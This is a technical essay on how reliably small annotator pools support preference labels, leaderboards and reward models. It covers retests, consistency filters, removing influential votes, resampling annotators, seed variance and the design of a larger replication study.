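Some of the 9.2% could reflect differences between individuals rather than between experts and crowdworkers, because each pool is represented on an item by only two people, and two pairs from the same population would also disagree sometimes. As a rough check, the last column shows what would happen if experts and crowdworkers were interchangeable and, on every item, a random person picked the more popular response with probability 0.66, called a tie with probability 0.18 and picked the other response with probability 0.16.

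| | MultiPref | Interchangeable annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts agree on an item | 49.9% | 49.4% |
| Both pairs are unanimous | 27.6% | 24.4% |
| Unanimous pairs give different labels | 23.6% | 21.4% |
| Unanimous pairs choose opposite winners | 9.2% | 9.2% |

The fit is close, considering that the same three probabilities apply to every item. The 9.2% could therefore arise without any general difference in taste between experts and crowdworkers. Separating the two explanations would require knowing how often two pairs of experts choose opposite winners, but MultiPref has only one pair of experts per item.

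Jha does have other evidence that the pools differ. Three language models judged the same comparisons and agreed with the crowdworkers' labels 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points more often than with the experts'. If the pools were interchangeable, the models should have agreed with both equally often. The difference may hold for experts and crowdworkers in general, or only for the people who worked on MultiPref.

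Either explanation is a problem for a developer with a small pool. Two annotators who agree can seem more reliable than they are, because on about one item in eleven another agreeing pair chose the opposite response.

### How the ranking stayed the same

Jha also ranked the six language models by their average win rate and got the same ranking with the experts' labels as with the crowdworkers'.

This is possible because a win rate averages many labels, and reversals in opposite directions cancel. Suppose crowdworkers prefer model M to model N on 600 of 1,000 items, and experts reverse 92 of the 1,000 labels, 55 against M and 37 in its favor. M then has 582 wins. Its win rate has fallen by only 1.8 points and it is still ahead, even though about one label in eleven has changed.

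Changing from experts to crowdworkers shifted the six models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. The gaps between neighbouring models, from the top of the ranking to the bottom, were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. Most of these gaps were large enough that the shifts didn't change the order. Jha calculates that the two models 0.8 points apart had a 38% chance of trading places, though they didn't.

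The unchanged ranking is therefore partly luck, as Jha emphasises. At least one model changed position in 28% of the new samples of items that Jha drew from the dataset. With more models in the same range of win rates, the gaps between them shrink and swaps become more likely. Jha puts the chance of at least one change at 86% for ten models and above 99.9% for twenty.

Those two percentages are less reliable than they look. Jha trusts the formula behind them because it gives 28% for six models, which matches the resampling. But that calculation assumes the six models are evenly spaced, 4 points apart. With the actual, uneven gaps, and treating neighbouring pairs as independent, the same formula gives about 61%, so the match may be a coincidence. The general point still holds, because putting more models into the same range must bring some of them close together.

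### What reversed labels would do to a reward model

Ranking six models takes only six averages, but a reward model learns from the label on each item, and a reversed label trains it in the wrong direction on that item. If d is the reward gap in favour of response A, the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to d is 1 − σ(d) when A is labelled the winner and −σ(d) when A is labelled the loser. Changing A's label from winner to loser therefore lowers the slope by 1, whatever the gap.

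How the reversals affect the reward model depends on whether they have something in common. Suppose one pool prefers the shorter response on 70% of items, which gives a fitted gap of 0.85 in favour of shorter responses, and a second pool reverses 9.2% of all labels.

| Which labels the second pool reverses | Shorter response wins | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| a random 9.2% | 66.3% | 0.68 |
| only wins for the shorter response | 60.8% | 0.44 |
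| only wins for the longer response | 79.2% | 1.34 |

In the first case, the two reward models encode the same preferences but differ in strength by a fifth. In the other two cases, the same number of reversals either halves the gap or increases it by more than half, and training the language model harder would widen the difference in its outputs.

The win rates in MultiPref shifted only slightly, which hints that the reversals did not all reflect one preference about a trait that differs between the six language models. If the experts had disliked long answers, for example, the wordiest model should have lost many of its wins. But a shared preference about a trait that varies as much among one model's answers as between models would hardly change the win rates, though a reward model could still learn it from the individual items.

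Jha did not train any reward models and calls the effect on them a conjecture. It is plausible, since reward training uses the item labels, but the 9.2% alone is not enough to predict how much two reward models, one trained on each pool, would disagree.

### Which annotators are easiest to predict

Accuracy on left-out annotators is an average over people, and some people are harder to predict than others. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, studied which ones. They collected 46 English datasets in which people had rated texts, for instance for politeness or hate speech. They then ran 15 algorithms on each, most of which try to predict what a particular annotator would answer. (Researchers call this approach perspectivist, because it keeps each person's view where others would take a majority vote.)

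The researchers calculated a disagreement score for each annotator. For each text the annotator rated, they took the share of its other raters who gave a different rating, then averaged these shares. They also recorded the share of texts the annotator had not rated. They then used a regression to relate both numbers to the algorithms' error on that annotator, comparing annotators only within the same dataset and algorithm. The error is the mean squared error divided by the square of the rating range, so that errors on scales of different lengths are comparable.

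| An annotator one standard deviation above average in | Change in error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| disagreement with others | +0.025 | +0.016 to +0.033 |
| share of texts not rated | +0.001 | −0.001 to +0.003 |

On a scale from 0 to 100, an increase of 0.025 adds 250 to the mean squared error, which would raise a typical error of 30 points to 34. The effect of disagreement remained when the researchers left out any one family of algorithms and when they resampled the families of datasets. The number of ratings had no significant effect, and its direction seemed to vary with the dataset.

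The first result partly follows from arithmetic, since an algorithm that learned only the average rating of each text would already do best on people near the average. It still gives reason to doubt that a model with a separate term for each person will serve everyone equally well. Researchers also can't use the disagreement score alone to distinguish people with firm, unusual views from people who click at random. They have to check whether people repeat their choices, because a better algorithm could learn to predict only the first group.

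The second result is more surprising. The number of ratings a person had given made at most a small difference in these datasets, since the upper end of the interval, 0.003, is about an eighth of the effect of disagreement. In the simulation by Barreto and colleagues, accuracy on a new annotator rose steeply with the number of that annotator's choices, but the simulated annotators made no mistakes, unlike real ones. The algorithms that Lowmanstone and colleagues tested may also improve little with extra ratings.

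People who rate many texts may also differ from people who rate few. Lowmanstone and colleagues compared annotators who had given different numbers of ratings and did not remove ratings from anyone, so they warn that the result is only a correlation. It does not establish that another hundred choices from the same person would be useless. They also included every annotator in the training data, because some of the algorithms require it. Since the study used ratings instead of pairwise choices and did not test new annotators, it does not directly show how accurate a Bradley-Terry model would be for someone absent from the training data.

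Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that dataset builders who want accurate models should work on guidelines that increase agreement between annotators. This is sound advice for the robot tasks, because the guidelines define what the robot should do. It is riskier when the model is meant to predict the choices of a population of readers, because a developer can also increase agreement by hiring people who think alike. The reward model's accuracy on its own annotators will then improve, but it may not predict anyone else's choices any better.

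## How far fitted scores move when questions are repeated or votes removed

A developer with one small annotator pool often cannot afford a second for comparison, but can still change the data or the training, refit the scores and see how far they move. Each type of change detects a different kind of error.

| Test | Error it detects | Error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the same annotators the same questions again | inconsistency within each annotator | differences between annotators |
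| Remove the most influential votes | a result that rests on very few votes | a bias that many votes share |
| Leave out one annotator | a result that rests on one person | views that nobody in the pool holds |
| Retrain with a new random seed | randomness in training | anything peculiar to the pool |

### Asking the same person twice

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one that drew on stored facts about the participant and one that did not. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 pairs (68.0%).

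Participants could also answer "about the same", and switching to that answer the second time counted as a change, so the other 24 pairs were not all reversals. If participants had answered at random the second time, with ties as common as in the rest of the data (18%), they would have matched their first choice 41% of the time.

The retest gives an estimate of within-annotator variance if ties are ignored. An annotator who picks a response with probability p makes the same choice twice with probability p² + (1 − p)². If p is the same for every pair, 68% agreement implies that annotators choose the response they usually prefer 80% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.39.

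A retest alone does not show how much people differ from one another. For that, the developer also needs to know how often two different people agree on the same items. Write p_h for the probability that annotator h prefers response A on one item. If a person's two answers are independent given p_h, then

same-person agreement − different-person agreement = 2 × (variance of p_h between people).

If people agreed with themselves 68% of the time and with each other 60% of the time, the variance of p_h would be 0.04 and the standard deviation 0.2. If the two rates were equal, everyone would have the same p_h, and asking a new person would be no more informative than asking the same person again. The memory study could not measure how often people agree with each other, because each participant judged answers to their own questions.

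The 68% is also rough. Even if the 75 comparisons were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be 57% to 79%, and with only ten people the real interval is wider. Participants repeated 73.9% of the choices they had first called "much better" and 58.6% of those they had called "slightly better". The difference is 15 percentage points with a standard error of 11, so it could be due to chance.

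People may answer more consistently when questions depend less on taste. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then rated the same pairs again after a delay with the order reversed. They gave the same rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. This is fairly consistent, since repeating an exact rating is harder than picking the same side twice, but 24 cases are very few.

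### Inconsistent ratings in two larger datasets

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for inconsistency in two datasets that other researchers had collected. In PRISM, people rated language models' responses. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) chose 150 prompts, many of them deliberately borderline, and had the same 100 people rate all of them from 0 (benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible).

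Nobody rated the same PluriHarms prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find pairs of similar prompts. They called two ratings by one person inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points. By this rule, 35.7% of 673 pairs of ratings in PluriHarms were inconsistent, as were 19.9% of 683 in PRISM. An appendix gives about 55% for PRISM at the same similarity threshold, from 43,933 pairs, so the rate depends heavily on which pairs the researchers include.

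Some of these differences may be reasonable, because the two responses were not identical in 70 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs. In 44 pairs, though, the same person rated the same prompt and response from the same model. One person rated the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues selected all 44 pairs because the ratings differed by at least 15 points, so these cases show that large changes occur but not how often.

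PluriHarms treats three of the seven prompt pairs as equivalent requests in different words. On those pairs, an annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. The rate was 5% for two questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives and 24% for two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One annotator rated the reactor requests 100 and 0. However, the average ratings for the reactor requests also differed (79.6 and 64.7), so annotators may have seen a difference in meaning that the researchers did not.

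All of these are ratings, which can change even when a person's choices would not. Someone who rates everything 20 points lower on their second day counts as inconsistent under the 15-point rule every time, yet still ranks the responses in the same order. Inconsistency rates for ratings don't reliably show how often people would reverse a pairwise choice.

### What a consistency filter removes

Developers could drop inconsistent annotators before fitting the reward model. Ghafouri and colleagues report that dropping them reverses the majority judgment of whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts.

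Their filter grouped prompts by theme, such as child harm or privacy, instead of using repeated questions. The researchers measured how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme, then divided this by the variation expected from grouping the same person's ratings at random. A ratio near 1 means that knowing a prompt's theme does little to help predict how the person will rate it. They split the annotators at the median ratio into two groups of about 50.

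For each prompt, they repeatedly drew five annotators and took the majority verdict, counting a rating above 50 as harmful. Compared with drawing from everyone, the verdict flipped on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when they drew only from the consistent half, and on 11 (7.3%) when they drew only from the inconsistent half. The headline figure of 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two, in which case removing the inconsistent annotators flipped only 11.3% of verdicts.

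Removing any half of the annotators would flip some verdicts. If the share of annotators who call a prompt harmful varied evenly from 20% to 80% across the prompts, dropping a random half would flip about 10 of the 150 verdicts. The researchers saw 17 flips, which is more, but not by much.

The filter had a clearer effect on average ratings. The consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful than the inconsistent half, and the correlation between a person's inconsistency and their average rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is not random noise, because less consistent people tended to judge prompts more permissively.

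Another explanation is that the filter removes people who draw finer distinctions. Suppose one annotator rates every prompt about children at 95, while another rates five such prompts at 10, 30, 50, 80 and 95 according to what each one asks for. The first passes because their ratings don't vary within the theme, but the second may well fail, even if they would give exactly the same ratings again. PluriHarms has prompts at every level of harm, so careful annotators should give varied ratings within a theme.

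Li and colleagues found that safety models predicted people's ratings significantly better when adapted to each person. Adapting the models would not help if the disagreement were only noise, so the permissive annotators whom the filter removes may hold real views, though the result does not show how much of their variation is noise.

A filter based on true retests would avoid this problem, but it would tend to remove people with mild preferences, who repeat their choices less often than people with strong ones. In the earlier pool with reward gaps of +3, −1 and −1, the first annotator would repeat a choice 91% of the time and the other two 61% of the time. A 75% cutoff would keep only the first annotator and move the fitted gap from −0.01 to +3. Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest weighting annotators by their consistency, which would move the gap in this pool to +0.25.

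A developer also needs many repeated questions to measure one annotator's consistency, and Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20. With 20 repeats, someone whose true consistency is 80% still has about a 9% chance of scoring below 70%. The researchers say it is still an open question whether filtering or weighting improves a reward model.

In the memory study, researchers filtered comparisons rather than people, dropping every "slightly better" choice because of the low retest rate. This left 291 of 673 choices between the two responses. Their reward model correctly predicted 72.8% of the remaining choices for participants who weren't in its training data. The filter also changes whose preferences count, because it removes nearly all the choices of annotators who rarely say "much better".

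Removing weak preferences can exaggerate reward gaps. Suppose annotators prefer A to B in 63 of 100 comparisons, and that 40 of the 100 are strong preferences, 30 of which favour A. The fitted gap between A and B is 0.53 with all the comparisons and 1.10 with only the strong ones.

### Removing the most influential votes

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, asked how few votes someone would have to remove to change a leaderboard. Testing every set of votes would take far too long, so they used an approximation to find a set whose removal was likely to change the leaderboard.

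Each vote has a weight of 1 if it stays in the data and 0 if it is removed. The slope of a score gap with respect to a vote's weight is roughly that vote's contribution to the gap. If model A has beaten model B in 70 of 100 votes, the slope is 1/70 for each of A's wins and −1/30 for each loss, so removing one loss should raise the gap by about 0.033. Refitting without that loss raises it by ln(70/29) − ln(70/30), or about 0.034.

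The losses have larger slopes because they were less probable under the fit. In a Bradley-Terry fit, a vote's slope is proportional to the difference between the actual result and the predicted probability, and it also depends on how the votes link the models together.

To test whether removing votes would change the top-ranked model, Huang and colleagues compared the leader with each other model, starting with the closest. They ranked the votes by their effect on the gap between the two scores, removed the most influential ones and refitted the scores exactly, so any change they report does occur when those votes are removed. The method can still miss a smaller set of votes that would change the leader, because several votes may have little effect individually but a large effect together.

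| Leaderboard | Votes in total | Votes removed to change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena, language model as judge | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% |
| Search Arena, human votes | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench, language model as judge | 2,400 | 40 | 1.67% |
| MT-Bench, expert votes | 3,355 | 92 | 2.74% |

The top two models on Chatbot Arena were both versions of GPT-4. Huang and colleagues removed two votes in which a GPT-4 version had lost to a model far down the ranking. They then showed both pairs of answers to GPT-5.1, which judged that a typical user would have preferred GPT-4's answer each time. The voters may have been careless or had unusual tastes, but in either case a developer who deletes such votes after seeing their effect is choosing which model ranks first.

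These figures are for the most damaging deletions possible, so they don't show that losing two ordinary votes would usually change the ranking. When Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes (about 575), the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. For each of the other datasets, it did so in all 100.

If removing a few votes changes the leader, the top two models were almost tied. If A beats B by 5,010 votes to 4,990, removing 21 of A's wins reverses the order, even though there are 10,000 votes. If A leads by 70 to 30, reversing the order requires removing 41 of the 100 votes. Huang and colleagues confirmed that margins matter by taking the second-placed model out of the Chatbot Arena data. Changing the leader then required removing 38 votes, and 63 when they took out the second- to fifth-placed models.

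Chatbot Arena also publishes a ranking that treats models as tied if their confidence intervals overlap. Removing 29 votes, or 0.05% of the total, was enough to change which models shared first place in that ranking.

MT-Bench was more robust than Chatbot Arena even though it had far fewer votes. Its 58 expert annotators, mostly graduate students, compared only six models, using answers to 80 questions designed to separate strong models from weak ones. The experts may have helped, but MT-Bench's ranking was also fairly robust with a language model as the judge, while both versions of Chatbot Arena were fragile. The questions and the set of models therefore probably mattered more than who judged the answers.

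So the size of the annotator pool does not determine whether a ranking is stable. Even a large pool cannot separate two models that people like about equally, and the ranking from a small pool can be very stable but wrong for everyone else. If three annotators each prefer A to B in all of their 1,000 comparisons, removing votes cannot put B ahead, even if most of the population prefers B.

Huang and colleagues deleted individual votes regardless of who cast them. The 58 MT-Bench experts cast an average of about 58 votes each, so the 92 deleted votes are fewer than two experts would typically cast. Those votes probably came from many people, but deleting every vote from two experts could change the leader if those two had unusual preferences. To test this, a developer has to delete all the votes from chosen annotators.

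### Leaving out one annotator at a time

In the pool with reward gaps of +3, −1 and −1, the fitted gap depends almost entirely on whether the first annotator takes part.

| Annotator left out | Fitted gap, A minus B |
|---|---|
| none | −0.01 |
| the one with a gap of +3 | −1.00 |
| either one with a gap of −1 | +0.45 |

Removing either of the other two annotators reverses the sign of the fitted gap, so this test distinguishes the pool from one whose annotators are all nearly indifferent.

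Statisticians can turn these results into a standard error, known as the jackknife. If d_h is the fitted gap without annotator h, d̄ is the average of these gaps and m is the number of annotators, the standard error is

√[ ((m − 1)/m) × Σ (d_h − d̄)² ].

The jackknife figure here is 0.97, but it is very uncertain because it comes from only three people. If each annotator made 1,000 comparisons, the usual formula for independent comparisons would give 0.04.

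Leaving out each annotator in turn means retraining the reward model once per person. Each retrained model has fewer comparisons to learn from, a third fewer in a pool of three, and this alone can change its scores. A fair check therefore compares it with a model trained on the same number of comparisons drawn from the whole pool. The developer can also test how well the retrained models predict the omitted annotator's choices. A model may predict these badly even if its scores barely changed when the annotator was removed.

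### Resampling annotators

The usual bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling individual comparisons with replacement and refitting the scores many times. Huang and colleagues point out that its guarantees assume independent draws from a target population, and that this assumption fails when one annotator supplies several votes.

To fix this, the developer can resample annotators, drawing as many as there are in the pool, with replacement, and including all the comparisons by each one drawn. If an annotator is drawn twice, their comparisons count twice. The spread of the refitted scores then includes the differences between annotators.

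With the gaps of +3, −1 and −1, there are only four possible results.

| Times the draw includes the +3 annotator | Probability | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | −1.00 |
| 1 | 44% | −0.01 |
| 2 | 22% | +0.97 |
| 3 | 4% | +3.00 |

The standard deviation of these results is 0.92. Resampling the 3,000 individual comparisons instead would give about 0.04.

Resampling by annotator is much better than ignoring which annotator cast each vote, but it is unreliable with so few annotators because it can only reuse the people already in the pool. If 20% of the population strongly object to a response, 51% of random pools of three will include none of them, and resampling those pools cannot reveal the objection.

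The intervals are also too narrow. Suppose, for the earlier estimate of how often people prefer the shorter response, that each of three annotators has made enough comparisons to settle their own rate. The chance that a draw contains only the annotator with the lowest rate is 1 in 27, or 3.7%, and the same is true for the highest. A 95% interval cuts off only 2.5% at each end, so it always runs from the lowest annotator's rate to the highest. It misses the population average whenever all three rates are above it or all three are below it. If rates are symmetric around the average, this happens 25% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

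The next table extends the calculation to larger pools, assuming that people's rates follow a normal curve.

| Annotators | How often the 95% interval contains the population average |
|---|---|
| 3 | 75% |
| 5 | about 85% |
| 10 | about 90% |
| 40 | about 94% |

A pool of about 40 annotators, like InstructGPT's, is therefore large enough for this method to work well on a simple average if they contribute roughly equally and resemble a random sample of the target population.

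### Retraining with a different seed

The randomness in training comes from a seed, which typically sets some of the network's starting weights and the order of the training data. To measure the effect of this randomness, a developer changes only the seed.

The most recent evidence comes from language models, not reward models. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained three language models by five procedures, with three seeds each, and measured how closely their answers agreed with Democratic positions. The typical standard deviation between seeds ranged from 0.012 to 0.076, depending on the model and procedure. The paper suggests that GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, adds randomness because the model generates new responses during training. Models also generate responses during RLHF, so the language model can vary between runs even if the reward model stays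 fixed.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that variance between training runs was about twice the variance from the choice of test questions. An error bar that accounts only for the choice of questions would have to be about 1.7 times as wide to account for both.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models based on Google's Gemma 2B, using the same preference data and settings for each. The models gave widely different scores to one correct answer about who created Superman.

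That example may overstate the disagreement. Only the gaps between rewards matter, so a fair test would compare the gap between two responses to the same prompt across the ten models. If one model scores the responses 8 and 6 and another scores them 3 and 1, the models agree completely, because the gap is 2 in both.

### What an ensemble can and cannot detect

Developers can train several reward models with different seeds and use them together as an ensemble. The average score is less random than any one model's, and the spread shows where the models disagree. Banerjee and colleagues use the spread to make the language model more cautious. Write R(y) for the average score of response y, v(y) for the variance of its scores and π₀(y) for the starting model's probability of writing it. In their method, the ideal trained model writes y with probability proportional to

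π₀(y) × exp(R(y) / (βv(y))),

where β controls how far the model can move from where it started. In a simulated choice among three responses, they gave the worst response a very uncertain score. A model that ignored the uncertainty did worse than choosing evenly among the three in 39% of 1,000 trials. Taking it into account reduced this to 0.15%.

The formula needs care with Bradley-Terry scores because its result depends on where the developer sets zero. Suppose two responses both score 2, with variances of 1 and 4, and β is 1. The formula multiplies their probabilities by 7.4 and 1.6 before rescaling, which gives more weight to the more certain response. If the developer subtracts 4 from every score, the reward gaps stay the same, but the factors become 0.14 and 0.61, which gives more weight to the less certain one.

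A bigger limitation for small pools is that every model in the ensemble is trained on the same people's choices. If three annotators all like short answers, ten reward models trained on their choices will probably all score short answers highly. The spread between the models' scores will be small, so the method will treat the preference as reliable. Banerjee and colleagues also assume that errors in the scores are independent across responses, but a taste shared by the pool shifts many scores together.

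In a second experiment, the researchers tried to allow for differences between people by asking language models how widely a diverse population would disagree about a text. The models returned a range of scores, and the researchers calculated a variance from its width. This variance is a language model's estimate of disagreement, so a developer would still have to check it against real annotators.

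### Separating seeds from annotators

If a developer trains one reward model on each annotator's comparisons, the models will differ for three reasons: the annotators have different preferences, each annotator made a limited number of noisy choices, and each training run had a different seed. Call the resulting variances in a fitted reward gap V_a, V_c and V_s. With K seeds per annotator, the averages for different annotators have variance

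V_a + V_c + V_s/K.

Suppose each of six annotators has five training seeds. If the gap has a variance of 0.40 between seeds for the same annotator, seeds contribute 0.40/5 = 0.08 to the variance between the six annotators' averages. If the averages have a total variance of 0.50, the other 0.42 comes from the annotators and their noisy choices. With only one seed per annotator, the expected total would be 0.42 + 0.40 = 0.82, and nearly half of it would come from the seeds.

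To separate the last two sources, the developer can split each annotator's comparisons into two random halves and train on each half, again with five seeds. Both halves come from the same person, so differences between them come only from noise in the choices, the particular items in each half, and the seeds. If the averages for the two halves have a variance of 0.28, subtracting 0.08 for the seeds leaves 0.20. Halving the data roughly doubles this remaining variance, so V_c is about 0.10 for the full set and V_a about 0.32.

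The developer can use small groups in place of single annotators if each person made too few comparisons to train a model. The groups must not share members, because overlap would make their results look more alike than those of separate pools. More seeds reduce V_s/K and more comparisons reduce V_c, but neither makes up for having few annotators. With six annotators, the 95% interval for the between-annotator standard deviation runs from about 0.6 to 2.5 times the estimate.

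## What a larger replication would have to show

Supporting any claim about people outside the pool requires new annotators. The number and choice of annotators depend on what the developer means by saying the reward model generalises.

### Five meanings of "it generalises"

| The reward model also works for | Evidence the developer needs |
|---|---|
| new prompts | accuracy on new items, with the same annotators judging them |
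| new people from the same source | accuracy on held-out annotators whom the developer recruited in the same way |
| a different annotator pool | accuracy on people from another source, who judge the same items |
| a later date | new choices by the original annotators and by new recruits |
| training a language model | held-out annotators' choices between that model's responses and those of a model trained on another pool's reward |

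Barreto and colleagues call accuracy in predicting the training annotators' other choices "intra-user generalisation", and accuracy in predicting the choices of anyone in the population "inter-user generalisation". They argue that a reward model with one score for everyone achieves neither, because it predicts the choices of an imaginary average person. That standard is too strict for practical purposes, because on items where 95% of people agree, a single score can predict 95% of the choices of people who took no part in training.

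A later test needs both the original annotators and new recruits to explain any change in choices. If the original annotators now choose differently, their tastes or standards have changed. If they choose as before but the new recruits choose differently, the developer is probably reaching different people.

### Recruiting the pools

The developer starts by naming a target population specific enough to sample from, such as "adults in Brazil who ask a chatbot for everyday advice" rather than "users." Outsiders can rarely check this step for existing systems. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis that found developers of major language models had virtually stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds after 2022.

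The next step is to recruit pools of several sizes from that population, with nobody in more than one pool. In the design below, every pool makes 3,000 comparisons, so the larger pools don't also have more data.

| Annotators per pool | Number of pools | Comparisons per annotator | Annotators in total | Comparisons in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29 | 1,000 | 87 | 87,000 |
| 10 | 10 | 300 | 100 | 30,000 |
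| 30 | 4 | 100 | 120 | 12,000 |
| 100 | 2 | 30 | 200 | 6,000 |

Another 116 people make 50 comparisons each, and the developer uses these comparisons only for testing. That brings the total to 623 people and 140,800 comparisons. The developer trains three reward models per pool, each with a different seed, for a total of 135 models.

An annotator who makes 1,000 comparisons may get tired, while one who makes 30 probably won't, so the small pools could do worse because of fatigue rather than their size. A replication could spread the work over several days to help reduce fatigue, and look for signs of it by checking whether annotators' later choices are harder to predict than their earlier ones.

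### Items, repeats and records

Two pools of annotators can appear to agree because the responses they compared didn't differ in ways that would divide them. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), 15,000 people in five countries chose among four responses to everyday prompts. Language models wrote the responses, and the researchers selected some of them to reflect opposing values, such as religious tradition and secular reasoning. People's choices varied widely within every country. When the researchers gave 21 language models the same prompts in English, the values in the answers matched only 41% of people's preferences. In 60–80% of cases, four answers from one model included none that leaned towards tradition, or none that put economic and physical security first.

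A developer who samples both responses from one language model may therefore never offer the choice that would divide the pools. Zhang and colleagues addressed this by asking the model for four responses at once that represent diverse values, which raised the share of sets with at least one traditional response from 15% to 60%. Items made this way will overstate how often people disagree in ordinary use, so the replication also needs ordinary items, with separate results for each kind.

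Annotators should share some items. If each annotator judges 10 items from a common core of 100, about 62 people will judge each core item, which is enough to see how the population divides on it.

Each annotator should also repeat three items in a later session, with the two responses in the opposite order, which would give 1,869 repeats across 623 people. Three repeats are too few to measure one person's consistency, but pooling them across annotators would give a good estimate of the average within-annotator variance. Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend rewording some items to detect preferences that depend on the phrasing. They warn that consistency checks cannot detect when annotators interpret the question differently. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both can still repeat their choices perfectly.

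The developer has to keep an identifier for each annotator, which can be anonymous, and set the rule for excluding annotators in advance. *PriorProof* (2026), which measures how novel the techniques in mathematical proofs are, shows why this matters in a small pool. The researchers computed their results with four annotators, then dropped one who took a median of about seven seconds per answer and agreed only weakly with other judges. On repeated questions, that annotator was fully consistent in 4 of 12 groups, against 9 to 11 for the others. The exclusion looks reasonable, but it removed a quarter of the pool after the researchers had seen the results. *PriorProof* recommends that future studies register the exact exclusion rule beforehand and keep dated records of every response.

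### How many annotators to recruit

The earlier variance formula gives the number of annotators, m, needed for a 95% interval of ± w around a population-wide rate:

m = (1.96/w)² × (τ² + σ²/n).

For a half-width of 3 percentage points, with τ = 0.15 and σ² = 0.2275 as before, the requirements are as follows.

| Comparisons per annotator | Annotators needed | Comparisons in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,068 | 1,068 |
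| 10 | 194 | 1,940 |
| 50 | 116 | 5,800 |
| 1,000 | 98 | 98,000 |
| unlimited | 97 | unlimited |

Increasing the comparisons per person from 50 to 1,000 reduces the number of people needed by only 18 and requires about 17 times as many comparisons in total. The same formula applies to a reward model's accuracy on held-out annotators, with the model's accuracy on each person's choices in place of that person's rate. The formula accounts only for error from which people are sampled and from noise in their choices, not from which items they compare, so the items must also be numerous and varied.

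The number of annotators needed depends heavily on τ, which nobody has measured well for this kind of work. If the total variance of a choice stays at 0.25 and each annotator makes 50 comparisons, the developer needs 32 annotators when τ is 0.05 and 283 when it is 0.25. A pilot study with 40 people would narrow this range. If the pilot estimate of τ were 0.15, the upper limit would be about 0.195, so a cautious developer would recruit 181 people.

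To estimate the difference between two populations to within 3 points, the developer needs 231 annotators from each, because both groups contribute error.

### More items or more people per item

Researchers who compare language models on a fixed budget must also choose between collecting one judgment on each of many items and many judgments on each of a few. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, studied this choice with a simulator fitted to five datasets of human labels. They simulated one model that answered exactly as people do and another that did so with some noise mixed in, then checked how large a budget they needed to detect the difference.

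The best design depended on the scoring method. For agreement with the majority label, one or two judgments per item worked best on four of the five datasets, while 100 worked best on the fifth, which had 12 possible labels. Comparing the full split of opinion on each item required far more judgments per item, typically 80 or more, but a total budget of only 250 to 1,000 judgments. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), an earlier study from the same line of work, also found that collecting as many as 100 responses per item could make results more reproducible for a fixed budget.

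In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) conclude from simulations that around 1,000 annotations can be enough. That figure is too low for a replication. It applies when the worse model has 30% noise mixed into its answers, and two reward models fitted to different annotator pools may differ much less. The simulator also draws every judgment independently, as if each annotator judged only one item.

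Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* by resampling real annotators together with all of their judgments. In one dataset, the same people had labelled comments in batches of 20. Accounting for the batches raised the number of judgments needed to detect a difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500. In another dataset, with 20% of the worse model's answers changed, 25,000 judgments were enough when the researchers ignored who made them, but 50,000 were not enough when they kept track of the annotators.

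The replication needs the 100 core items to show how people divide, and the many other items, with a single judgment each, to train the reward models on a wide range of prompts.

### Comparing the reward models

Once the reward models are trained, the developer scores a fresh set of items with all of them and calculates the reward gap on each item. The developer then correlates the gaps for each pair of pools of the same size and plots the average correlation against pool size.

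The shape of that curve shows how much the choice of people matters. Suppose a person's gap on an item is a shared gap plus a personal deviation, and a pool's reward model recovers its members' average gap. The expected correlation between two pools of m people is then m/(m + 1) if the two parts have equal variance across items, and m/(m + 0.1) if the personal part has a tenth of the shared part's variance.

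| Annotators per pool | Personal and shared parts vary equally | Personal part has a tenth of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 30 | 0.97 | 0.997 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.999 |

Real correlations will be lower because of noisy choices and random seeds. The correlation between models that share a pool and differ only in their seed is roughly the highest that could be expected. A developer can inflate the curve by including easy items, where one response is plainly broken, because all pools will agree on those.

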